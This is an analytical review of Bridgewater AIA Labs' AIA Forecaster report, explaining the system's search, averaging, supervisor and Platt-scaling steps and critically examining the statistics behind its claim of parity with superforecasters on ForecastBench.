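# The AIA Forecaster technical report and its claim to match superforecasters on ForecastBench

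## What was claimed, and what the system was compared with

The AIA Forecaster is software that estimates the probability of future events. It uses a large language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to search news sources and reason about what it finds. Alur, Stadie and colleagues described the system and its results in *AIA Forecaster*, a technical report from November 2025. They work at Bridgewater AIA Labs in New York, part of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates. According to Bridgewater's *AIA Labs*, the firm's co-chief investment officer Greg Jensen leads the lab, and its larger project is to build an "artificial investor" that would match or exceed expert humans in every part of an investor's work.

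Alur and colleagues write that their results on ForecastBench, a public benchmark that scores people and AI systems on questions about future events, are "statistically indistinguishable from human superforecasters". Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and later researchers identified through forecasting tournaments. Alur and colleagues add that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first work that "verifiably achieves expert-level forecasting at scale".

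In the abstract, the authors describe performance "equal to" that of superforecasters, which is a stronger claim than "statistically indistinguishable", the phrase used elsewhere in the report. "Statistically indistinguishable" means that a significance test found no difference between the two sets of scores beyond what chance could readily produce. Such a test can miss a real difference if there are few questions or if scores vary widely from one question to the next. The authors should be held to the weaker claim, since that is the one they tested.

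### Judgmental forecasting and the Brier score

The claim covers only judgmental forecasting, in which a forecaster estimates a probability by weighing past experience and unstructured material such as news articles and scientific reports. In statistical forecasting, an analyst instead fits a mathematical model to tabular data. Alur and colleagues give the example of predicting a property's future value. Recent prices of similar properties fit easily into a statistical model, but a news article about a neighbouring building that has begun to tilt does not, even though anyone who read it would lower their estimate.

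Superforecasters are a demanding standard. In the research that Alur and colleagues review, a crowd's combined forecast often beats individual experts, and superforecasters consistently beat the crowd. Superforecasters are rare, and skill in one domain does not necessarily carry over to another.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of both sides. For a forecast p and an outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the score is the squared difference between them. The score for a set of n questions is the average:

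Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who gives every event a probability of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

Statisticians call the Brier score "strictly proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. If an event has a true probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q. For an event with a true probability of 80%, the expected score is 0.16 for a forecaster who states 80%, 0.20 for one who states 100%, and 0.25 for one who states 50%.

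The second term, q(1 − q), depends only on the event, so no forecaster can remove it. Every competent forecaster will get low Brier scores on a set of near-certain events and high scores on a set of toss-ups. Raw scores are fair to compare only when they come from the same questions. Comparing an AI system with superforecasters therefore requires questions that superforecasters have already answered, and, as Alur and colleagues note, nobody can collect human forecasts for a past date. ForecastBench is one of the few sources of such forecasts.

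### How ForecastBench works

Karger, Chen, Tetlock and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark in *ForecastBench*, and the Forecasting Research Institute runs it. An automated system gathers questions every night from nine sources. In the original design, the organisers released 1,000 questions to AI teams every two weeks, and the teams had 24 hours to return forecasts.

Market questions come from the prediction markets and forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that pays one dollar and trades at 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. On a forecasting platform, users submit probabilities and the site publishes a combined figure. Here, "market price" means either figure. A typical market question is whether the Cavendish banana will account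 for less than half of the world's banana exports in any year before 2035. Forecasters give a single probability that the question will resolve to "yes".

ForecastBench generates dataset questions from data series using fixed templates. The sources include ACLED (a database of political violence and protest), FRED (an economic data service), Yahoo Finance and tables on Wikipedia. One question asks whether the daily average temperature at the weather station in Abbeville, France, will be higher on a given date than on the day forecasts are due. Another asks whether a particular chess player's rating will rise by at least 1%. Each dataset question has eight resolution dates, at 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and at one, three, five and ten years, and the forecaster gives a separate probability for each.

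Alur and colleagues describe their main ForecastBench set as having 498 questions, while the people in the human comparison answered 200. The set's count is higher because it includes forecasts of the same question at several dates. In the table that Karger and colleagues published, the 498 items are 76 market questions and 422 forecasts on dataset questions, with each of the four earliest dates counted separately. Forecasts of the same share price at 30 and 90 days have a lot in common, so the set contains less independent evidence than 498 separate questions would.

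Many market questions take years to resolve. Until a question resolves, the organisers score each forecast by its squared difference from the platform's crowd forecast on the previous day. Once the outcome is known, they use that instead. The overall score in the 2024 paper is the average of the mean score on dataset questions and the mean score on market questions, so each type counts for half.

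The benchmark's central rule is that every question must be unresolved when a forecaster submits an answer. This prevents a language model from memorising the outcome in training or finding it with a search engine. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger restated the rule in *How well can large language models predict the future?* when the Institute redesigned the benchmark in October 2025, saying that they do not backfill forecasts for past rounds or give models resolved questions.

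### The human round of July 2024

The superforecasters in the AIA comparison took part in a single exercise, with forecasts due on 21 July 2024. Karger and colleagues drew 200 questions from the set of 1,000 and recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days. Each superforecaster first worked alone on 20 randomly assigned questions. About halfway through, they moved to a group stage, where they could read one another's forecasts and reasoning, discuss each question, and answer questions beyond their original 20. Each was guaranteed $1,000 and could earn bonuses for individual accuracy. Separately, 500 members of the public each answered 20 questions in a one-hour survey.

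Each question received at least three superforecaster responses, with an average of eight, and at least 40 responses from the public survey, with an average of 49. Karger and colleagues used the median, or middle, response as each group's forecast, and Alur and colleagues did the same. The median reduces the effect of one extreme guess. For example, forecasts of 10%, 20% and 70% have a median of 20% and a mean of 33%. But when a question has only three responses, the "superforecaster" forecast is one person's estimate.

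Participants saw an existing forecast when they answered the market questions. For example, one question asked whether a politician in a G20 country would blame a deepfake for a major election defeat before 2025. The survey screen showed the Metaculus community prediction, 29%, and the date the organisers recorded it, 12 July. Karger and colleagues reproduce this screen from the public survey and write that superforecasters had "a similar initial experience". A superforecaster could accept the market forecast, adjust it, or look up a newer one. The human scores on market questions therefore reflect judgment made with a market forecast available, and the fair AI comparison is with a system that also had that forecast.

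The exercise may understate what superforecasters can do. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the answer, argues this in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. It says that even its basic projects put 16 or more superforecasters on each question and let them update as news arrives, whereas the 2024 participants faced many questions in little time. These points agree with the published description of the round. The company's statement that participants "did not work in teams" is harder to reconcile with the group stage. A later post, *Not So Fast*, says they worked "largely alone", which is closer to what Karger and colleagues describe.

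Even so, the superforecasters were clearly more accurate in 2024. Their median forecast had an overall Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public's median and 0.122 for the best language model of the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Karger and colleagues found the superforecasters' lead over the model significant, with a p-value below 0.001, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times if the two were equally accurate. Claude's prompt included the market price. The best model without the price scored 0.136, and access to recent news articles did not improve the models' performance.

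That result concerns an earlier generation of models, but the human forecasts it used are still used today. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, this time on questions that were open when the systems answered. The Institute had last surveyed superforecasters in 2024, so it had to use statistical extrapolation to compare scores from different questions.

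### Forecasts made before the events and after them

The AIA comparison has the opposite strength and weakness. Alur and colleagues ran their system on the same questions that the superforecasters had answered, so they did not need to extrapolate. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, before anyone knew the outcomes, while Alur and colleagues tested the AIA Forecaster retrospectively, after the events. They gave it the questions as of the original date and tried to withhold everything published since.

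This difference matters most for judging the claim. If its date filter fails, a system with a search tool can read an article from December 2024 while forecasting as of July 2024, which a person forecasting in July 2024 could not do. Such failures are hard to prevent because publishers update web pages after publishing them. Alur and colleagues call this problem "foreknowledge bias". They looked for leaked answers and concluded that these did not materially affect the scores.

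A retrospective test also lets developers score a system, change it and score it again on the same questions, which the superforecasters could not do. Alur and colleagues acknowledge the practical appeal, writing that waiting for events to happen "precludes rapid iteration". They took some precautions against the risk that some design choices would suit the particular questions in the test.

The result thus uses ForecastBench's questions and human forecasts but does not follow its rule that questions must be unresolved when forecasts are made. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, lists it among several claims of parity with top forecasters that depend on retrospective tests. The synthesis treats such tests as inconclusive, though it rates the AIA report as the most careful of the group. AI systems have since come close to expert humans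 in live tests. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems, but the margin was not statistically significant.

### The limits that the authors state

Alur and colleagues restrict their claim to unconditional yes-or-no questions, such as "will X happen by Y date?" They say significant further work would be needed to choose among several outcomes (such as which stock market sector will perform best), estimate quantities (such as the next inflation figure), or make conditional forecasts (such as a president's approval rating if the country enters a recession). Conditional forecasts are often the useful ones for decision-makers because they help predict what would follow from each option. They were still an open problem a year later, when Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting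 Agenda*, put them first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

The authors also call ForecastBench "a relatively easy forecasting benchmark", right after presenting the headline result. They object that some of its questions, such as those on chess ratings, have no bearing on policy or economics. Partly for these reasons, they built MarketLiquid, a harder set of 1,610 questions from 322 actively traded prediction markets, on which their system was less accurate than the market price. They had no superforecaster forecasts for these harder questions, so "expert-level" in the report's broader claim means matching superforecasters on ForecastBench.

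Alur and colleagues' last reservation is that success on one task is hard to extrapolate to another that looks similar, because language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence and do not always reason consistently. They caution that their results do not remove "the need for human oversight" in high-stakes decisions. They end the same closing discussion more confidently, suggesting that AI forecasters "may soon achieve superhuman performance".

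## How the system makes a forecast, and what each step adds

The AIA Forecaster runs the same language model ten times on each question. Each run researches the question separately and produces a probability, and the system averages the ten probabilities. A supervisor agent, which also uses the language model, then looks for disagreements among the runs, searches for information that could settle them, and may replace the average. Finally, a fixed formula moves the result away from 50%.

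In each run, the model writes a search query, reads the results, and decides whether to search again and for what. No run has access to the others' results, so one may find a fact that the others miss. Alur and colleagues print part of the model's reasoning on a ForecastBench question from 21 July 2024, which asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50-metre freestyle on 20 August. The record had stood for 14 years, which the model took to imply a chance above 99% that it would survive any given week. The model allowed for the swimmers then arriving in Paris for the Olympics, and cut its estimate from 98% to 97% to "hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns".

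The supervisor agent reads the reasoning from all ten runs and runs its own searches, often to check a factual claim or look up a base rate (how often similar events have happened). It then gives a new probability and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction as high, medium or low. The system uses the new probability if the rating is high and otherwise keeps the mean of the ten runs. If the result for Cielo's record were 97%, the formula would turn it into a final forecast of about 99.8%.

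### The choice of language model

The system uses OpenAI's o3 as its language model. Alur and colleagues compared o3 with other models on MarketLiquid, their set of prediction-market questions, running the system without its supervisor. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best Brier score that they accepted, 0.1195, followed by o3 at 0.1242, Qwen-32b at 0.1404, GPT-5 at 0.1412, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.1456 and GPT-4o at 0.1485. They rejected a score of 0.1076 from OpenAI's OSS-120b because its searches had often returned leaked outcomes.

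The difference between Sonnet 4 and o3 was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and the authors preferred o3 because its training data ended earlier. Sonnet 4's data run to March 2025, after the earliest MarketLiquid questions, so the model may have learned some outcomes in training. The report gives o3's cutoff as October 2023 in one place and May 2024 in another, but both dates are before the superforecasters' round in July 2024.

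Live results support the choice. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus entered many models, all with the same prompt, in a forecasting tournament. The o3 bot did significantly better than any bot using a different model, and finished second of 96 overall.

### Search

Karger and colleagues found in 2024 that access to news articles did not improve language models' forecasts. To test whether better search would help, Alur and colleagues switched off the supervisor and the final formula and compared several search methods on the 498-question set. The Brier score was 0.1230 without search and 0.1140 with the best agentic search, in which the model chooses each query based on earlier results.

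The authors used two commercial search services, which they do not name. In the non-agentic versions, the model wrote three queries at the start and could not follow them up. These versions scored 0.1217 with the weaker service, hardly better than no search, and 0.1174 with the stronger one. Agentic search improved the scores to 0.1182 and 0.1140, so the choice of service mattered about as much as the freedom to follow up. The authors suggest that the stronger service did better because it returned direct answers, while the weaker one returned web pages with little relevant information. They also think simple search methods partly explain the earlier negative findings.

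Their other explanation is that earlier researchers often gave models the market price, which already reflects much of the news. On the 76 market questions, the authors tested each combination:

| | No search | Agentic search |
|---|---|---|
| No market price | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| Market price given | 0.103 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096. Search improved the score by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it, so search and the price seem to have helped almost independently, at least on this small set. These figures only weakly support Alur and colleagues' conclusion that access to prices strongly reduces the effect of search.

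All these tests are retrospective, so a better search tool might have scored better partly by finding more leaked answers. A live test avoids that problem. On 64 markets that closed in August 2025, the system scored 0.1002 with search. Without search it scored 0.3609, which is worse than answering 50% every time. By then o3's training data were more than a year old, so much of this gap probably comes from having any recent news. The live test did not compare agentic search with simpler methods.

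There is little outside evidence on that comparison. Metaculus (2026), in its synthesis of bot tournaments and other research, rates the case for agentic search as strong, but relies heavily on the AIA tests. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that an in-house bot with agentic search placed 10th of 134 in the autumn 2025 tournament, while the best of its simpler bots placed 14th. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search arrangements. No search service was clearly best, and even the bot without research had a confidence interval that overlapped the leaders'.

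### Averaging ten runs

A single run, chosen at random for each question, scored 0.1182 on the 498-question set. The mean of ten runs scored 0.1140. The median scored 0.1138, and a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest forecasts, scored 0.1142, so the type of average made almost no difference.

The improvement follows from the way the Brier score squares errors. If a question has forecasts pᵢ with mean m, and the outcome is o, then:

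average of (pᵢ − o)² = (m − o)² + average of (pᵢ − m)²

The left side is the expected score of a run picked at random. The first term on the right is the score of the mean, and the second is the variance of the runs, a measure of their spread. Whenever the runs disagree, the mean therefore scores better than a randomly picked run does on average, whatever the outcome. Suppose two runs give 40% and 80%. If the event happens, they score 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.20, while their mean of 60% scores 0.16, which is better by 0.04. If it does not happen, the runs' scores average 0.40 and the mean scores 0.36, which is again better by 0.04.

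By the same arithmetic, the measured gain of 0.0042 implies that individual runs typically fell about 6.5 percentage points from their mean. Averaging cannot correct an error that all ten runs share, such as one caused by missing the same news report.

Each additional run also helps less, and the gains shrink quickly. When runs are independent, averaging five removes 80% of the variance and averaging ten removes 90%. Alur and colleagues saw this pattern on MarketLiquid, where they generated 50 forecasts per question and repeatedly drew groups of different sizes from them. Scores improved sharply between one run and five but only modestly between five and fifteen, and the team settled on ten.

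Averaging is common among successful bots, but tournament surveys give little evidence of how much it helps. In Metaculus' autumn 2025 survey, the *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*, 86% of the 29 prize winners who responded combined several forecasts. Only 39 developers responded in total. In the following survey, Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, bots that combined forecasts scored slightly lower than those that did not, but the correlation (−0.19 across 41 bots) was not statistically significant. These bots also differed in their models, research and budgets, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of averaging.

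Metaculus tested this more directly by combining the forecasts of different bots and comparing each combination with professional forecasters. The top bot alone trailed the professionals by 4.51 points per question, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. The AIA Forecaster does not have this problem because all ten of its runs use the same model and method.

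### The supervisor agent

Alur and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model to combine the ten forecasts. When the model had to pick the best one, the Brier score was 0.1191. When it could write a new forecast after reading all ten, but could not search, the score was 0.1168. Both scores are worse than the simple mean's 0.1140. They read the model's reasoning and found that the model gave too much weight to outlying opinions.

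The score fell to 0.1125 when the supervisor could search and its revision was used only if it was highly confident. On 34% of questions, the resulting forecast was at least as accurate as the three best individual runs, and on 5% it was no more accurate than the three worst. The comparison does not separate the benefit of the extra searches from that of the confidence rule. The technical report also does not state how often the supervisor was confident enough to change the forecast.

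The supervisor improves the score by only 0.0015 over the mean of the runs, which is the relevant comparison because the system would use the mean if it had no supervisor. The gain appears to be 0.0074 in the report's table of supervisor designs because the baseline there is a single run, which scored 0.1199. The single-run score differs by more than 0.0015 between two of the report's tables (0.1182 and 0.1199), although single runs are noisier than averages.

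In Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers*, an entrant in the spring 2026 tournament describes using Claude Opus to combine forecasts, then switching it off because it was not reliably better than the median. This agrees with the poor result for merging without search.

### Platt scaling

The last step corrects for hedging. Alur and colleagues found that language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, and that changing the prompt did little to help. They suspect this tendency comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards answers people prefer.

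Platt scaling adjusts a forecast p with the formula:

adjusted forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This raises the odds, p/(1 − p), to the power a. When a is greater than 1, forecasts move further from 50%, and a forecast of exactly 50% stays the same. The authors set a to √3, or about 1.73. A forecast of 80% becomes about 92%, and one of 10% becomes about 2%.

Whether this helps depends on how often the events happen. One of the paper's examples of hedging is a forecast that a US corporate bond index would rise over a month. The model's reasoning included the fact that the index had risen in about 61% of past months. Its first estimate was 62%, and its final forecast was 60%. The formula turns 0.60 into about 0.67. If such events happen 70% of the time, the expected Brier score falls from 0.220 to about 0.211. If they happen 60% of the time, as originally forecast, the expected score rises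 from 0.240 to about 0.245. The index did rise, but judging whether 60% was too cautious requires results from many questions.

On the 498-question set, scaling improved the mean forecast's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, with most of the benefit coming from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. More confident forecasts have little room to improve. For instance, moving Cielo's 97% to 99.8% improves the score on that question by less than 0.001. Scaling worsens the score of a forecast on the wrong side of 50%.

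The authors took √3 from earlier work by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, to avoid choosing a value that happened to suit the test questions. They also tested values learned from data. Fitting the value to the benchmark itself, while leaving out each question in turn, gave a score of 0.1071, which is only slightly better than the fixed value's. Fitting it to an older collection of questions gave 0.1104, which is better than no scaling but loses about 44% of the gain from the fixed value.

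Fixing the value of a in advance still leaves some risk of overfitting, because the authors also compared correction methods on these questions. One alternative, log-odds extremization, which applies the same formula to a geometric average of the ten forecasts, scored 0.1085. Two methods that learn a correction from data scored 0.1097 and 0.1119. Platt scaling had the best score, but the authors also chose it because they could apply it after the supervisor had revised the forecast.

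Results from Metaculus's earlier tournaments support this kind of correction. Metaculus's *Can AI Outpredict Humans* reports that in 2024, events to which bots gave a 29% chance happened only 12% of the time. The AIA formula would have lowered that 29% to about 17%. Metaculus later found that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 across two quarterly tournaments, a larger gain than the AIA Forecaster's.

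The evidence from 2026 is less favourable. In the spring survey, Metaculus found that bots whose code pushed forecasts towards the extremes tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.30), but the result was not significant after correcting for the 33 features tested. Some entrants quoted by Metaculus had tried such adjustments and removed them, while another said that calibration had worked. One entrant blamed a poor season on switching to Claude Opus 4.6, which turned out to be overconfident. The AIA formula would make an overconfident model's forecasts worse, so the right value of a probably depends on the model.

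### How much each step contributes to the final score

The main comparisons on the 498-question set are:

| Step | Score without it | Score with it | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic search | 0.1230 | 0.1140 | 0.0090 |
| Averaging ten runs | 0.1182 | 0.1140 | 0.0042 |
| Supervisor, compared with the mean | 0.1140 | 0.1125 | 0.0015 |
| Platt scaling of the mean | 0.1140 | 0.1076 | 0.0064 |

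These improvements cannot be added together. The score with agentic search is the same as the score for the mean of ten runs, which suggests that the search comparison already included averaging.

The supervisor's contribution to the final result is harder to work out. The full system's headline score is 0.1076, exactly the figure that Alur and colleagues give for Platt scaling of the plain mean. If scaling had improved the supervisor's forecasts as much as it improved the mean, the full system would have scored about 0.106. The supervisor and scaling may correct some of the same errors, so that the supervisor adds almost nothing when scaling is also used. Or the scaling figure may already include the supervisor, in which case part of the 0.0064 improvement comes from the supervisor. Alur and colleagues describe the figure as scaling "the arithmetic mean", but they also cite the same table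 as evidence for combining scaling with the supervisor. A score for the full system with only the supervisor removed would show which explanation is right, but they do not give one for this set.

On MarketLiquid, o3 without the supervisor scored 0.1242, while the full system scored slightly worse, at 0.1258. These figures come from separate tables and perhaps separate runs, so they do not show that the supervisor made the forecasts worse, but its benefit on these harder questions remains unconfirmed.

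Differences this small are hard to measure, and the authors report no significance tests for the individual steps. In *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), FutureSearch, which builds its own AI forecaster, found that a difference of 0.010 between two systems had a margin of error of about 0.003 on 1,810 questions. With 498 questions, the margin would be nearly 0.006. It would be smaller for two versions of one system, which usually give similar forecasts, but the supervisor's gain of 0.0015 is still too small to accept without a test.

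The gains may also depend on the model. When FutureSearch switched GPT-5.5 from FutureSearch's research software to software supplied by the model's developer, the score improved by 0.009. A similar switch made no significant difference to Claude Opus 4.8 at a comparable setting. The AIA component tests used o3, so anyone using a newer model would need to repeat them.

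## How the parity scores were computed and what they show

On ForecastBench's main set of 498 questions, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.1110. Alur and colleagues also compared them on an updated set of 602 questions and, separately, on the 76 market questions within the main set. They give these Brier scores:

| Forecaster | 498 questions | 602 questions | 76 market questions |
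|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.1076 | 0.1099 | 0.0753 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.1110 | 0.1152 | 0.0740 |
| *p-value, system against superforecasters* | *0.152* | *0.095* | *0.433* |
| Public (median) | 0.1451 | 0.1510 | 0.1035 |
| o3 alone | 0.1221 | 0.1262 | 0.1096 |
| Best earlier ForecastBench entry | 0.133 | 0.145 | 0.107 |
| Market price | – | – | 0.096 |

"o3 alone" is the system's language model without the rest of the system. The best earlier entry is the leading language model on ForecastBench's leaderboard for these questions.

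The system led the superforecasters by about 3% on the main set and 5% on the larger one, and trailed them by about 2% on market questions. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the system's leads over the public and over o3 alone were significant on the two larger sets. Alur and colleagues say they could not test its lead over the best earlier entry because Karger and colleagues had not published the language models' individual forecasts.

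The superforecasters' score is 0.111 here but 0.096 in the original ForecastBench paper because the two papers weight the same forecasts differently. ForecastBench gives half the weight to each type of question, while Alur and colleagues weight all 498 items equally, so the 422 forecasts on dataset questions carry 85% of the weight. The system's lead comes entirely from these questions, on which their figures imply it scored about 0.113, compared with 0.118 for the superforecasters. With ForecastBench's weights, the overall scores would be about 0.094 for the system and 0.096 for the superforecasters, and the lead would shrink from 0.0034 to about 0.0015.

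### The paired bootstrap test

The p-values come from a paired bootstrap, a method that Alur and colleagues took from the ForecastBench paper. For the main set, it works as follows:

1. For each of the 498 items, subtract one forecaster's Brier score from the other's. The average of these differences is the gap between the two overall scores, 0.0034.
2. Subtract that average from every difference, so that the new average is zero. The adjusted differences represent a world in which the two forecasters are equally accurate overall.
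3. Draw 498 of the adjusted differences at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, and take their average. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Count how often these averages are at least as large as the real gap. A p-value of 0.152 corresponds to about 1,520 of the 10,000.

Comparing the forecasters question by question makes the test much more sensitive, because a hard question raises both scores and subtracting one from the other removes most of that shared difficulty. In Karger and colleagues' results, the 95% confidence intervals overlapped, at 0.076 to 0.116 for the superforecasters and 0.099 to 0.146 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the paired test still found a highly significant difference.

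### Why a non-significant result does not prove equality

The p-value of 0.152 means that a gap this large would be unsurprising if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It is not the probability that they are equally accurate.

Two other results in the technical report show how weak the standard is. On the 76 market questions, the market price scored 0.096 and the superforecasters 0.074. The market price did about 29% worse, but the p-value is 0.069, so at the usual 5% threshold it is also "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. On MarketLiquid, the system scored 0.1258 and the market price 0.1106, with a p-value of 0.057. Alur and colleagues say the system trails the market there, but if they used the same wording as they do for superforecasters, they would call the two indistinguishable.

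Researchers can support a claim of equal performance with an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, ideally before seeing the results. They then test whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. In practice, they check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

Alur and colleagues did not run an equivalence test, but their p-values allow a rough estimate of its result. On the main set, a one-sided p-value of 0.152 means the gap is about one standard error from zero, so the standard error is about 0.0033. The 90% interval then runs from a system lead of 0.009 to a superforecaster lead of 0.002. The system would pass with a margin of 0.010, which is slightly less than the superforecasters' lead over o3 alone. It would fail with a margin of 0.005, but only because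 it might be better than the superforecasters by more than that.

The 76 market questions provide much less evidence. The interval for the difference in scores runs from a system lead of 0.011 to a superforecaster lead of 0.014, and a lead of 0.014 would be nearly half the superforecasters' lead over the public. The close scores on market questions are therefore compatible with a substantial difference in skill.

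These estimates assume that the p-values are one-sided, meaning they count only chance gaps in the observed direction. The AIA Forecaster technical report does not specify whether they are. If they were two-sided, they would imply a smaller standard error for the 76 market questions than for all 498, which is unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute also uses one-sided p-values when it calls models statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Two-sided values would be about twice as large, roughly 0.30, 0.19 and 0.87.

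### Randomness in the forecasts themselves

Alur and colleagues resampled the questions but kept every forecast fixed. Their p-values therefore account for chance in which questions were included in ForecastBench, but not for the somewhat different probabilities the system would give if they ran it again. They acknowledge this omission, and elsewhere in the report they warn that neglecting this kind of uncertainty "may threaten both internal and external validity" in other research on AI forecasting.

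Averaging ten runs makes the system more stable, but the supervisor agent's searches and judgments also vary. Running the whole system several times and resampling the runs as well as the questions would account for this randomness, and would probably give a wider interval and a larger p-value.

The human score has a similar problem, since a different group of superforecasters would have produced different medians. The score also depends on how their forecasts are combined. Alur and colleagues report that the superforecasters' mean forecast scored 0.1123, compared with 0.1110 for the median, a difference of more than a third of the system's lead.

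### Overlap between the question sets

The three comparisons don't seem to be independent results, because they all appear to rest on the single round of human forecasts from July 2024. The 76 market questions are part of the main set by definition. The 602-question set is a snapshot of ForecastBench from 14 August 2025, when the July 2024 round was still the only survey of superforecasters.

The dates also explain why the set grew. Dataset questions from the July 2024 round had a one-year resolution date, 21 July 2025, a few weeks before the snapshot. The main set has 422 dataset forecasts spread over four earlier dates, or about 105 per date, so a fifth date would add roughly the 104 extra items in the larger set. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes the comparison as covering two ForecastBench rounds, but it is better described as two scorings of one round.

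The p-value of 0.095 therefore does not independently confirm the p-value of 0.152. Treating them as results from separate experiments and combining them with a standard formula would give a p-value of about 0.075, which would exaggerate the evidence that the system is better. The larger set does add some information about one-year forecasts.

Alur and colleagues report that the superforecasters were more accurate than the system on 34.7% of the 498 items and 50.7% of the 602. These percentages correspond to 173 and 305 items, an increase of 132, but the larger set adds only 104 items. The researchers may have rerun the system for the larger set, or one of the percentages may be wrong.

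The forecasts within each set also overlap. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench's data, counts 90 market questions among the 200 that the superforecasters answered. The 422 dataset forecasts therefore come from only 110 questions, and forecasts on the same question for different dates are correlated. The outcomes of different questions can also be correlated, as when a fall in the stock market lowers many share prices at once.

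The bootstrap treats each item as independent, which makes the standard error too small. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own tests, though they expect the variety of topics and sources to limit its effect. Because they were reporting a significant difference, the weakness could have made them overconfident in it. In the AIA comparison, correcting the standard error would raise the p-values, so the differences would remain non-significant, but the data would also be weaker evidence against a real gap.

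If, for example, the score differences at a question's four dates had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average would be 2.5 times what it would be for independent items, and the standard error would be about 1.6 times as large. Applying that larger standard error to the whole main set would raise the p-value from 0.152 to about 0.26. The 90% interval would then run from a system lead of 0.012 to a superforecaster lead of 0.005. The data would no longer establish equivalence within 0.010, but they would still suggest that the system was not worse than the superforecasters by that much.

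A better test would resample whole questions, keeping all of each question's dates together. It could also group questions that depend on the same event or market.

### Scaling the human forecasts

The system scores better than the superforecasters only after Platt scaling, the final adjustment to its forecasts. Before scaling, it scored 0.1140 with a simple average and 0.1125 with the supervisor, both slightly worse than the superforecasters' 0.1110. The main comparison is between the system's scaled forecasts and unscaled human forecasts.

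This kind of mismatch has undermined an earlier claim. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a paper by Long Phan and colleagues in which a language model scored 0.0934 on 177 questions and a human crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). The researchers had applied Platt scaling to the model's forecasts but not to the crowd's. Without it, the model scored 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd.

Alur and colleagues agree that a fair comparison arguably requires the same correction on both sides, so they also applied the formula to the superforecasters' forecasts, using a range of values for the exponent a. The superforecasters scored best with an exponent of 1.72, almost the same as the system's 1.73. The system was still ahead, even though the superforecasters' exponent was fitted to these questions and the system's came from earlier research.

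This largely answers the objection that scaling gave the system an unfair advantage. The superforecasters' median was also too cautious on these questions, since an exponent above 1 improved it. Combined forecasts are often too cautious because several forecasters may each know a different reason to expect an event, and the median does not add those reasons together.

Scaling both sides shrinks the system's lead, because the humans' score improves and the system's stays the same. Alur and colleagues give no significance test for the scaled comparison. The two seem close with or without scaling, and which one scores better seems to depend on how the forecasts are processed.

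### The role of market prices

Without the market price, the system scored 0.085 on market questions. The headline score of 0.0753 matches the version that received the price.

That is a fair match for the superforecasters, some of whom clearly used the price they saw. Dominus quotes one who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

The result without the market price matters more to someone who needs forecasts on subjects that no market covers. Without the price, the system trails the superforecasters by 0.011 on market questions. Its score on the whole main set would rise only to about 0.109, still just ahead of the superforecasters, because market questions are a small part of the set. With ForecastBench's equal weights, it would score about 0.099 and fall behind their 0.096. Alur and colleagues warn that access to prices can hide differences in ability, especially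 when people extrapolate to areas without markets.

The system did more than copy the price it received. Copying alone would have scored 0.096. Bastani and colleagues found copying in another model, GPT-4.5, whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

However, the price that scored 0.096 was old. Alur and colleagues identify it as the price in ForecastBench's prompts, which the organisers recorded nine days before forecasts were due. Karger and colleagues also scored the price on the due date, and it got 0.073 on the same number of market questions. On this measure, anyone could have matched the superforecasters (0.074) and the system (0.075) by looking up the latest price.

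The newer price's score may overstate its accuracy, because scoring unresolved questions against later market prices favours forecasts that stay close to the price. At least 19 of the 76 questions must have had no outcome when Alur and colleagues scored them, since Dominus found that only 57 of the round's 90 market questions had resolved by August 2026. Alur and colleagues, however, say that every event in their benchmarks resolved by June 2025. Their superforecaster score of 0.0740 also agrees with the one in the ForecastBench paper, which suggests that they used the same interim scoring.

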